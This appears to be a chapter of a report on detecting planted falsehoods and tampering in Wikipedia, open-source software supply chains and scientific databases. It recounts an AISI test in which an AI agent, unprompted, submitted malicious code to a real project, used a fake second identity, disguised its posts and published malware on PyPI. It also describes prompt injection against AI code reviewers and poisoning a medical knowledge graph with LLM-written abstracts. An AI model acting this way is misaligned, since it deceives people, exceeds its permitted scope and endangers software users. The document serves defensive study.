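The score can still help identify careless sourcing. Wiki Education used Pangram to screen 3,078 articles created through its courses since 2022, and 178 were flagged. About half of its staff spent a month checking those articles. Only 7 per cent cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds contained statements that the cited source did not support. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence lacked support in its source. The staff did not report checking a comparable set of unflagged articles, so the study cannot show how much worse the flagged ones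 were.

For this reason, Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the sources. It removes the text from the live article and asks the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim. Text that passes this check can return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The contributor has to find the evidence, and a reviewer can check a quoted passage much faster than a whole book. The method would also catch a human who had invented something. But it depends on somebody noticing the text first, and an attacker who writes short edits by hand will not set off the detector.

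Volunteers on English Wikipedia work similarly. Their cleanup guide, as 林 describes it, suggests using odd wording to choose which sentences to examine, then checking the sources and the same author's other additions. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found AI-written paragraphs that cited real but irrelevant German and French sources, with the French one about a different creature.

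### Using AI to check citations

Checking whether a citation supports its sentence takes people a long time, but software can do part of the work. A checking program first breaks the sentence into separate claims, such as "the drug's daily limit is 40 milligrams". It then fetches the cited source, finds the most relevant passage, and has a language model judge whether the passage supports, contradicts or does not address the claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) proposes a similar system for scientific papers that also rewrites the claim more clearly before the search.

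Models have done fairly well at related tasks. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86 to 98 per cent accuracy. A model that can reliably find a number in a paper can compare it with the number in an encyclopedia. CLAIRE has helped editors find contradictions between articles. But neither result measures how often a program catches deliberate tampering with a cited sentence.

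Wu and colleagues tested seven language models in 2025 and found that, depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. A checking program should therefore show the reviewer the exact passage it relied on, so that the reviewer can check it. According to Lebleu, a volunteer has built an AI tool that helps find claims on Wikipedia that don't match their citations, but it still makes mistakes.

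A checker run on every existing sentence would flag many honest mistakes, making the few planted errors hard to pick out. Comparing each sentence before and after an edit would work better. If an edit changes 40 milligrams to 400 and the cited source supports only the original figure, there is a much stronger reason for a person to review it than if the checker had only found an unsupported sentence.

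A citation check could also follow a detector that costs less to run. In the example with 100,000 edits, the first detector flagged 90 tampered edits and 999 honest ones. Suppose a citation checker catches 90 per cent of the tampered edits that reach it and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 81 tampered edits and about 100 honest ones, so about 45 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two programs make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to miss small numerical changes, the result will be worse.

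Fetching and reading sources is also much more practical as a second check, when a program does it for a thousand flagged edits rather than for every edit. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, and *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* describes a model that had to score them all on servers without graphics processors. The paper on the reference-need model likewise concludes that small language models may offer the best balance of precision and speed.

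The program cannot retrieve some sources. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) assembled about 100,000 claims from the main text of 1,500 articles about people, with judgements of whether the cited sources support them. This is a useful test set for citation checkers, but it covers only claims whose sources software could collect from the web. An attacker can cite a printed book or a paywalled article, so edits that replace an accessible source with an inaccessible one deserve a person's attention.

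A citation checker will also pass a false dose that comes from a planted source. To catch the error, a reviewer still has to look up the drug in an independent reference, such as the national regulator's prescribing information.

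## Protecting code from planted changes

Unlike a false drug dose, which harms people who read and believe it, a planted change in code can run on the computers of people who have never seen the code. Code repositories therefore need reviewers to judge whether a proposed change is safe, and users need evidence that the package they install matches the code those reviewers read. The attacker who tampered with XZ Utils, a file-compression program, got past both defences.

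### How a stranger became a maintainer of XZ Utils

Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ Utils since 2009.

The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. Useful patches followed. In April 2022 a second name, Jigar Kumar, began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. In May a third, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin, the project's maintainer, replied that mental health problems and other things had limited what they could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested passing one of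 the versions to somebody else. By 29 June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Their email addresses never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, and neither wrote to the mailing list again after Jia Tan gained a larger role. They made one person's wish look like a community's, as sockpuppets do on Wikipedia, but to pressure a tired volunteer rather than to change an article.

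By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without Collin, and in March 2023 published a first release. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance that year, including translations and the build system. In June 2023 someone using the name Hans Jansen submitted a small speed improvement, which the backdoor later relied on. Collin, an honest and experienced maintainer, reworked the code and found nothing wrong with it, because it was harmless on its own. Jia Tan then merged it. Przymus and Durieux think it is still unclear whether the patch was part of the plan, though someone using the name Jansen urged Debian to adopt the tampered version in March 2024.

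On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some data files to the repository, supposedly for testing. Compression programs need test files like these, which people can't read the way they read code. The files contained most of the backdoor, disguised, but did nothing by themselves. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release file, the archive from which Linux distributions build their packages, included an altered build script that was not in the repository. The script put the backdoor into the finished program, where it would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in.

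Jia Tan then asked distributions to adopt the new version. When it caused error messages, Jia Tan explained them away and released version 5.6.1 with a corrected backdoor.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first tampered release. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, according to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The tampered versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. Freund was investigating a slow computer, not reviewing XZ, so the discovery is poor evidence that open code attracts enough readers to expose a backdoor. A backdoor that ran faster might have gone unnoticed and reached millions of servers.

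### The University of Minnesota's test of Linux review

Linux developers had faced a smaller test in August 2020, when Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, emailed them patches under invented names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug, but the researchers intended it to introduce a security flaw. They planned to warn the developers before anyone merged the patches.

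The test caused an uproar in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, banned contributions from the university after a further batch of poor patches. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reviewed the experiment's five patches and concluded that developers had caught or ignored the four faulty ones; the fifth was correct.

This result is encouraging but weak, because five patches are a small sample and a patch that everyone ignores has not been reviewed. The developers also rechecked 435 other changes from the university and judged most of them correct. They found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 that had been wrong but had since been fixed. Reviewers had therefore let through faults in about 15 per cent of these changes. Nobody had tried to hide those faults, so a skilled attacker could probably have got faults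 through at least as often.

The Minnesota patches came from unknown accounts and needed someone else's approval. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to approve changes, and then no longer had to persuade a reviewer.

### The AI agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack into simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended methods.

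Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that, during a test, Mythos 5 noticed that a server in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub. The agent decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project and wait for the server to download it. The project's owners had nothing to do with the test. The agent researched the maintainers, opened an account and submitted the code, then submitted a rewritten version after a maintainer refused the first. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, it also created a second account to pose as another person endorsing the change. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

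The maintainer still refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it on an isolated system, which kept it from doing damage. The run ended when the agent used up its text allowance while still pressing for approval. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

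Across all the tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI's security staff were not watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, they noticed unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

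Anthropic first responded in August by calling for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirmed that Mythos 5 had affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). It hypothesised that the agent acted from "momentum", meaning that its notes on its earlier work may have made the attack look like an approved plan.

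Replays of the incident on simulated systems suggest that the agent was hard to divert. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2 per cent of continuations from the middle or later stages, and in 5 per cent when researchers added evidence that the targets were real, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the agent's notes in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and the agent attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

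Eight models then went through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less. The low rates may be misleading, because the newer Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model usually said that the results it was seeing were fake.

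A maintainer faces the same pull request whether a person ordered the attack or an agent chose it. The difference does matter for deciding who was responsible, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to descriptions of the agents as rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. A person who wanted to repeat the XZ campaign could now give much of the work to an agent. The AISI agent made its attempt in days with brand-new accounts, which helped people see through it. An agent that first contributed good patches for two years would be much harder to refuse.

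### What human review can catch

Requiring a second person to approve each change stops a single maintainer, or someone who has stolen a maintainer's password, from quietly adding code. This rule would have made it harder for Jia Tan to change the repository, since Jia Tan was merging some of the changes alone.

A second person reviewing code still misses many flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application containing seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. The flaws were ordinary, and the developers knew they were looking for security problems.

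If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing a planted flaw, at least one of two reviewers working independently would notice it 1 − (2/3)² of the time, or about 56 per cent. But reviewers who skip the same things are not independent, so two people who both ignore unreadable test files are no better than one at catching a flaw hidden there. A two-reviewer rule also fails if the attacker controls both accounts, or if the second reviewer approves whatever a trusted colleague sends.

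To guard against attacks like the one on XZ, a project can refuse data files unless the contributor also supplies readable code that generates them. It can also require a second approval for any change that affects the build, the automated tests or the release, however small it looks. Under these rules, a reviewer would have seen Jia Tan's test files and had reason to question them. The rules would not have revealed the altered build script, because Jia Tan never put it in the repository.

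### Limits on new contributors

A project can cap the number of pull requests newcomers may have open, bar them from changing build files, or require a maintainer's approval before running automated tests on their code. These limits help against agents that submit changes in bulk. Simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence that simple obstacles work. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, their stated reason was usually a practical barrier rather than the harm it would do. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on opening a GitHub account because it could not get past a test meant to block bots.

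The same finding is also a concern, because a more capable model will get past more obstacles. Limits on newcomers don't stop an attacker who is willing to contribute for long enough to become established. Jia Tan would have passed any probation period shorter than a year.

When a project chooses a new maintainer, knowing who the candidate is may be more useful than counting their patches. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records that participants at a US government meeting on software supply chains wanted to identify who had developed their software and assess how far to trust those developers. Many good contributors use pseudonyms for sound reasons, so requiring legal names from everyone would deprive projects of valuable help. A project could ask for more evidence of identity only when giving someone the power to merge or release code, for example by having two known developers from other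 projects vouch for them.

Contribution records might also help to identify a false persona. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that nobody had yet tried to automatically detect behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects. Possible signals from the XZ case include email addresses with no earlier history and accounts that appear only to support one person. None is conclusive, because honest people also open new email accounts and complain about slow maintainers. Maintainers can protect themselves more simply by never granting access in response to pressure, and by treating a run of impatient messages asking for a new maintainer as a reason to wait.

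### AI reviewers and how attackers mislead them

A language model can read every change and every dependency, which no volunteer has time to do. It can flag changes that don't match their descriptions, such as a spelling fix that also edits the build system. But the model also reads any text the attacker includes with the code, and it may treat some of that text as instructions, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

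Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a US research institute, gave coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI a task that vendors often advertise, checking someone else's code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run the attacker's commands on the user's own computer. The agents' built-in safety measures did not prevent this.

The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it would. AI Now argues that nobody can fix the weakness within current models, because these models cannot separate data from instructions. It also doubts that human supervision helps much, since people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them, which shows that the threat extends beyond researchers' demonstrations.

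A project can still use an AI reviewer if it limits what a misled one can do. The reviewer should run on an isolated machine, without passwords, access keys or permission to approve or merge changes. This prevents attackers from using hidden text to take over the maintainer's computer. Hidden text can still cause the model to describe bad code as safe, so the model's approval should never count as one of the two approvals that a project requires. Its warnings are more useful because a person can check them.

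### Signatures, build records and reproducible builds

Once reviewers have accepted a change, users need a way to check that the released package contains the reviewed code and nothing else. Four techniques partly meet this need.

Git already links versions with hashes, and a developer can sign each commit to add evidence that they approved it. Maintainers can also sign the release file so that anyone who downloads it can detect later changes.

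SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used set of requirements for build records. At the first level, the project supplies a record of the build. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each build so that the people who started it cannot forge the record. A good record includes the exact version of the repository and the instructions the service followed.

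Sigstore is a free public service for signing software. A developer or build service proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that expires after about ten minutes, so nobody has to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore also records each signature in a public transparency log, where a project can look for signatures in its name that it did not make.

With a reproducible build, anyone can build the package again and get a bit-for-bit identical file. If several independent people do so and their hashes match, no single compromised build machine can have altered the file. The method requires care because many programs store the date or a folder name in the finished file, which makes even untampered builds differ.

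### Which checks would have exposed the XZ release

Signatures would not have helped, because Jia Tan was a real maintainer and could sign whatever the project released. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's announcement on a security mailing list, advised against trusting even older release files from the project's website, because the attacker clearly had access to the signing key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that public logs of signatures make a hidden backdoor much harder to activate. That seems too optimistic for a case like this one, since a log would have shown that Jia Tan signed version 5.6.0, which everyone already believed.

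A build record could have exposed the tampering if distributions had refused any release without one. Jia Tan made the release file personally, outside any build service. A service working from the public repository would not have had the altered script, so Jia Tan would have needed to add it to the repository, where Collin and others could have read it and had some chance of noticing the attack. The record itself would not have made the script safe.

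Reproducible builds would have helped against the XZ backdoor only if they started from the repository. Distributions treated the release file as the source. Rebuilding XZ from that file would have reproduced the backdoor every time, and the matching hashes would have been falsely reassuring.

Simply comparing XZ's release files with its repository would have raised false alarms. Przymus and Durieux point out that the two normally differ, because maintainers add generated files to releases to make the program easier to build. XZ releases contained many such scripts, so one more was not suspicious, and only its altered contents revealed the tampering.

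Some developers now try to make the release file itself reproducible. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), Josefsson reports exactly regenerating the release files of five programs, all of which Josefsson had personally released and had prepared with this in mind. To try the same with a later XZ release, version 5.8.1, Josefsson first had to imitate the computer setup its maintainers had used. Projects that want outsiders to check their releases therefore have to record their setup when they make each release.

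Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, looked for a way for Linux distributions to detect such backdoors themselves. NixOS is a distribution that builds packages from precise written instructions. The academic version, *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), proposes building a suspect package a second time from independently obtained source files and checking that the two results match exactly. If an altered script changes the finished program, the results differ and someone has to investigate.

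| Check | What a pass confirms | Would it have exposed the XZ release? | Would it expose a release made with a stolen publishing key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Someone with a developer's key approved each change | No, Jia Tan was a maintainer | No, the thief can publish without touching the repository |
| Signed release file | Someone with the signing key approved the file | No, for the same reason | Only if users check it and the thief lacks the signing key |
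| Build record from a hosted service | Which source and instructions produced the file | Yes, if users had refused releases without a record | Yes, on the same condition, unless the thief also controls the build |
| Rebuilding from the release file | The finished package matches that file | No, the file already contained the altered script | No, if the thief altered that file |
| Rebuilding from the repository | The finished package matches the public code | Yes, once checkers had accounted for normal differences | Yes, on the same condition |

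Every check in the table compares the release with something else, so none can show that the repository is safe. A participant in the Python discussion *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?* noted that a backdoor could sit in a repository for years until a harmless-looking change activated it. A perfect build record would then lead users back to the backdoor's code, but only a reviewer could recognise it as malicious.

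### How stolen credentials defeated signatures on npm

The attacker behind XZ needed more than a year to gain a maintainer's powers, but a thief can get them immediately by stealing an access key. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used stolen keys to infect more than 500 packages on npm, the main public JavaScript registry.

When a developer installed an infected package, the malware in it searched the computer for access keys. If it found one that could publish to npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and released new versions. These came from an account that users already trusted, so the attacker did not have to build a reputation first. People who installed the new versions could have their own keys stolen in the same way. A second wave in November 2025 infected several hundred more packages.

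npm signs every package that it distributes. The signature lets a user check that the file is the one npm accepted, so it protects against someone who alters the package on its way to the user. But npm had accepted the infected versions through the normal process, and their signatures were as valid as any others. The stolen key defeated the signature without breaking it.

GitHub, which owns npm, responded by announcing shorter lifetimes for publishing keys and stricter login checks. It also encouraged projects to use "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts releases only from a named build service that receives a temporary key for each one. Developers then have no publishing key on their laptops for a thief to steal. The method doesn't help if an attacker can change the build instructions, and the malicious release may then come with a valid build record. Changes to those instructions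 therefore need a second person's approval as much as changes to the code do.

Users can also wait before installing a new version. People found the first npm infections quickly, so a week's delay would have protected many users. A week would not have been enough for XZ, which took 33 days to expose. Waiting also delays security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

A registry will usually accept a new package without human review. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in one of four incidents Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the Python registry, and compromised a security company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models in these incidents had been told they were in a simulation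 with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. PyPI had no equivalent of the GitHub maintainer who had stood between the agent and the project's users.

AI coding agents also increase the risk for companies that install code. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which an Israeli start-up examined 8,265 instruction files that companies had published for AI agents and found 120 that pointed to unregistered packages or web addresses. The researchers registered a few of the names and put harmless test packages there. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen more installations followed. A signature would not have warned anyone, because the researchers legitimately owned the names. A company can avoid this by letting its agents install only packages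 from a list that a person has approved.

### How widely projects use these checks

PyPI, Python's package registry, reported that 17 per cent of the files uploaded in 2025 came with a signed statement of their origin, and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. Both figures are now a year old and have probably risen. Neither measures how often users checked the statements. At the end of 2025, pip, the standard Python installer, did not verify them by default, so an attacker could publish a release without one.

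Reproducible builds are more advanced in some Linux distributions than in the registries. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from NixOS's collection, using versions dated between 2017 and 2023. Between 69 and 91 per cent of the rebuilt packages were identical to the originals, depending on the date of the version, and the share tended to rise over time. About 15 per cent of the failures were due to dates stored in the finished files, which developers can remove fairly easily. The rebuilds started from the same source files that the distribution had used, so even a high share of identical packages would not have ruled out another backdoor like the one in XZ.

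A maintainer with little time should start by protecting the publishing key, because a thief who has it can publish code without review. Moving releases to a hosted build service removes the key from the maintainer's laptop and produces a record of each build. The maintainer can then require a second person to approve changes to the build instructions. A project with only one maintainer has no second person, so companies that depend on it could help most by paying someone to review its changes.

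## Checking what enters a scientific database and what is changed in it

Scientists who use a database entry usually trust the depositor, because they can rarely check the entry without repeating an experiment that may have taken months. Software is easier to check, since anyone with the source code can rebuild a package and compare the hashes.

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of about 230,000 structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, accepts models from anyone. A US administrative judge wrote in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018) that this creates an "honor system". In the fraud case before the judge, PDB staff pointed out faults in several deposits and invited corrections, but the depositor ignored them and the faulty models entered the archive.

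False entries also spread to other databases and software. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, on the PDB. Other software copies descriptions from one sequence database to another, or extracts facts from millions of abstracts. People who rely on the results may never see the original entry.

### Fabricated protein structures

Scientists often find a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and measuring the scattered beams, called reflections. They use these measurements to calculate where the electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms to the result. A Protein Data Bank (PDB) deposit based on this method should contain both the model and the measurements.

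In 2006 *Nature* published three models of C3b, an immune system protein, from different laboratories. According to *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*, a comparison showed that one model differed from the others and had physically unlikely features. Suspicion spread to about a dozen structures by the same lead researcher, H.M. Krishna Murthy of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The US Office of Research Integrity eventually found that Murthy had falsified or fabricated 11 structures, reported in nine papers and 12 Protein Data Bank entries. The earliest papers dated from 1999, seven years before the comparison.

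Eight of the 11 models had more than one atom in the same place, and three had gaps between molecules too wide for a crystal to have formed. For six entries, the supposed measurements lacked the signal that the liquid in a protein crystal always produces. Murthy called these honest mistakes, but the judge rejected the explanation, partly because the same impossible features had recurred for nearly a decade. When challenged about the gaps, Murthy had submitted replacements. One closed the gap but put atoms on top of each other, and another was almost identical to the original, with some atoms shifted.

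Removing the entries took even longer than finding them. The university announced in December 2009 that it planned to retract all 12, according to RCSB PDB, which runs the archive's US site. The archive withdrew five after journals retracted the related papers, but kept the other seven, including two from a 2001 paper, until the Office of Research Integrity formally asked for their removal in April 2018. Waiting for an official finding protects honest depositors from false accusations, but here it left fabricated structures in the archive for more than eight years after the university's announcement.

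The Protein Data Bank now gives depositors a validation report, which they can pass to a journal's reviewers. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* reports that the validation methods used in it could identify the suspected fabrications. The experts who recommended these methods already knew about the case, so this is weaker evidence that the methods would catch a new kind of fabrication.

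### Crystal structures from paper mills

The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) holds more than a million crystal structures of smaller molecules. Its first large fraud was discovered by accident, when Ton Spek, a Dutch crystallographer, was testing the checking software of the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* on back issues and it produced warnings that nobody could explain. Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2009), in *Editorial*, announced that at least 70 structures in their journal were false, most of them published in 2007.

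The fraudsters had mostly reused genuine measurements. *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts* describes how they took a real structure, replaced one metal with another and presented the result as a new compound. Neighbouring metals in the lanthanide series have almost the same number of electrons, so the false model still fitted the original measurements quite well.

A larger case followed in 2022, when the fraud investigator David Bimler traced about 800 papers to a paper mill, a business that produces dubious papers and sells places on the author list. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which runs the CSD, identified 992 structures linked to the papers and put a warning on each. The table shows how many of these structures the centre had retracted by each date, according to its running account of the case, CCDC (2025).

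| Date | Structures retracted | Share of the 992 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 209 | 21% |
| November 2023 | 361 | 36% |
| March 2024 | 471 | 47% |
| December 2024 | 672 | 68% |
| December 2025 | 686 | 69% |

There were only 14 retractions in the last year, so the remaining cases may stay open for a long time. The database generally retracts a structure only after a journal has retracted the paper. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) reports that many of the papers appeared in predatory journals, which often have no interest in retracting them.

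A link to a suspect paper does not prove that a structure is false. The centre and one journal's publisher reviewed 39 of the structures and found no current concerns, which left 267 without a verdict. In December 2025 the centre decided to keep these searchable by name and formula but to withhold their three-dimensional coordinates. Scientists can still find out that someone published a structure, but its doubtful bond lengths and angles do not enter the centre's reference tables. Other databases could do the same when they suspect an entry but cannot prove fraud.

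François-Xavier Coudert, a computational chemist, told Singh Chawla that the database had probably caught people who faked structures "but not very cleverly". He thought a physically realistic fake could probably get through, but that making one is difficult and the databases are unlikely to contain thousands more.

### Honest errors and how databases copy them

Honest depositors also create entries that look suspicious. In *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank* (2025), Wlodawer, Dauter and colleagues compared the shapes of about 707,000 protein chains and examined 56 pairs of deposits that were nearly identical. Many depositors had submitted a new version without withdrawing the old one. In one pair, the two structures were supposed to contain different small proteins but matched in every respect, probably because someone had deposited the wrong file. The researchers could find no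 reasonable explanation for some other pairs.

Errors in sequence databases are far more common, because software writes most of the descriptions. When a laboratory deposits a new protein sequence, a program looks for the most similar sequence that already has a description and copies its stated function. If the first description is wrong, the copy is wrong too, and a program may later copy either one. After a few rounds, several databases agree only because their descriptions all come from the same mistake.

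Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked the stated functions of enzymes in four public databases. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* reports that average error rates in some major databases ranged from 5 to 63 per cent across six large groups of enzymes. The usual mistake was to give an enzyme a specific function when the evidence supported only a general one.

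A later paper, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, describes laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes. Some did not have the function listed in their database entries, and the researchers inferred that at least 78 per cent of the sequences in the class might be mislabelled. They chose a poorly studied class, so the figure does not indicate the error rate across whole databases.

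Expert curation reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes an error in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed protein database. The entry for protein P95544 named the wrong type of enzyme. A program then assigned the same wrong type to a similar protein, P94598, with a calculated probability of 1. When the researchers corrected the first entry, the program classified the second protein correctly.

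These studies measured error and did not look for fraud, but an attacker could exploit the same copying by putting one false description on a sequence with many close relatives. Databases can limit the damage by recording whether each description came from an experiment or from another entry, and by not counting copies as separate evidence.

Reactome, a database of biological processes, follows a similar principle. Its editors rely on two or more independent expert sources where they can, and outside reviewers check the result. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* reports that only 62 of Reactome's 39,806 references were to retracted papers. After reviewing the 90 affected reactions, the editors removed 18 and revised 66. They credit their policies for the low numbers, but they have no comparison database to show how much the policies helped.

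### Mass-produced papers and an invented disease

Many databases take their facts from published papers, so a paper mill can get its claims into them without submitting anything directly. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026) reports that the Retraction Watch database listed 62,735 retracted papers by 30 October 2026, 11,716 of them with a paper mill among the listed reasons for retraction. These totals exclude paper-mill papers that have not been retracted.

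Genuine data can also yield false findings. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large US health survey that anyone can download. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, examined papers that each linked one factor in the survey to one health condition. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, recount that researchers published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

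With this approach, chance alone produces findings. Suppose someone uses software to test 200 pairs of factors and conditions that have no real connection. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about ten will look statistically significant. If these are published in ten separate papers that don't mention the other 190 tests, they will look like ten discoveries. Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools and paper mills explained part of the rise in papers, but the rise alone does not prove it.

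Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded by refusing studies that rely on NHANES alone. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* notes similar concerns about papers that use open genetic data. Other researchers are trying to recognise mill papers by their text. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes a model developed from retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had linked to mills. Such a model learns from mills already caught, and papers from a new mill may be written differently.

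Even an obvious fake can enter the scientific literature. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The lead author's invented surname meant "loser", and one paper said it was entirely made up. By April, chatbots were describing the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some researchers also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. The preprint server later removed both.

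### Poisoning a knowledge graph with one abstract

A medical knowledge graph is a network of facts, such as "this drug treats that disease", that software extracts from papers. Scientists use it to rank drugs that might be worth testing against a disease. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single false abstract could change the ranking.

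In one study, researchers built a graph from 3,818,528 papers, covering 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. When they added one false link directly between a drug and a disease, the share of the drugs that ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease rose from 1.9 per cent to 64.3 per cent.

A real attacker would probably have to insert the link through a paper, so the researchers had language models write a plausible abstract containing it. They mixed this with the genuine abstracts and used standard software to extract the facts. One abstract was enough to move 71.3 per cent of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. New and rarely mentioned drugs were easier to promote, presumably because the graph held fewer genuine facts to outweigh the false one.

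A strict filter blocked much of the tampering's effect but also threw out many genuine links. When the researchers used GPT-4, then a leading model, to look for suspicious abstracts, it missed 78.2 per cent of the false ones. A graph built from preprints was easier to manipulate than an equally large one built from peer-reviewed papers, while larger and more varied graphs were more resistant.

The researchers added the abstracts to their own copy of the collection, so they did not have to get past a journal's reviewers. An attacker could also avoid reviewers by using a preprint server. Scientists would still have to test a highly ranked drug before it reached patients, but the ranking could waste their time and money or help someone promote a product.

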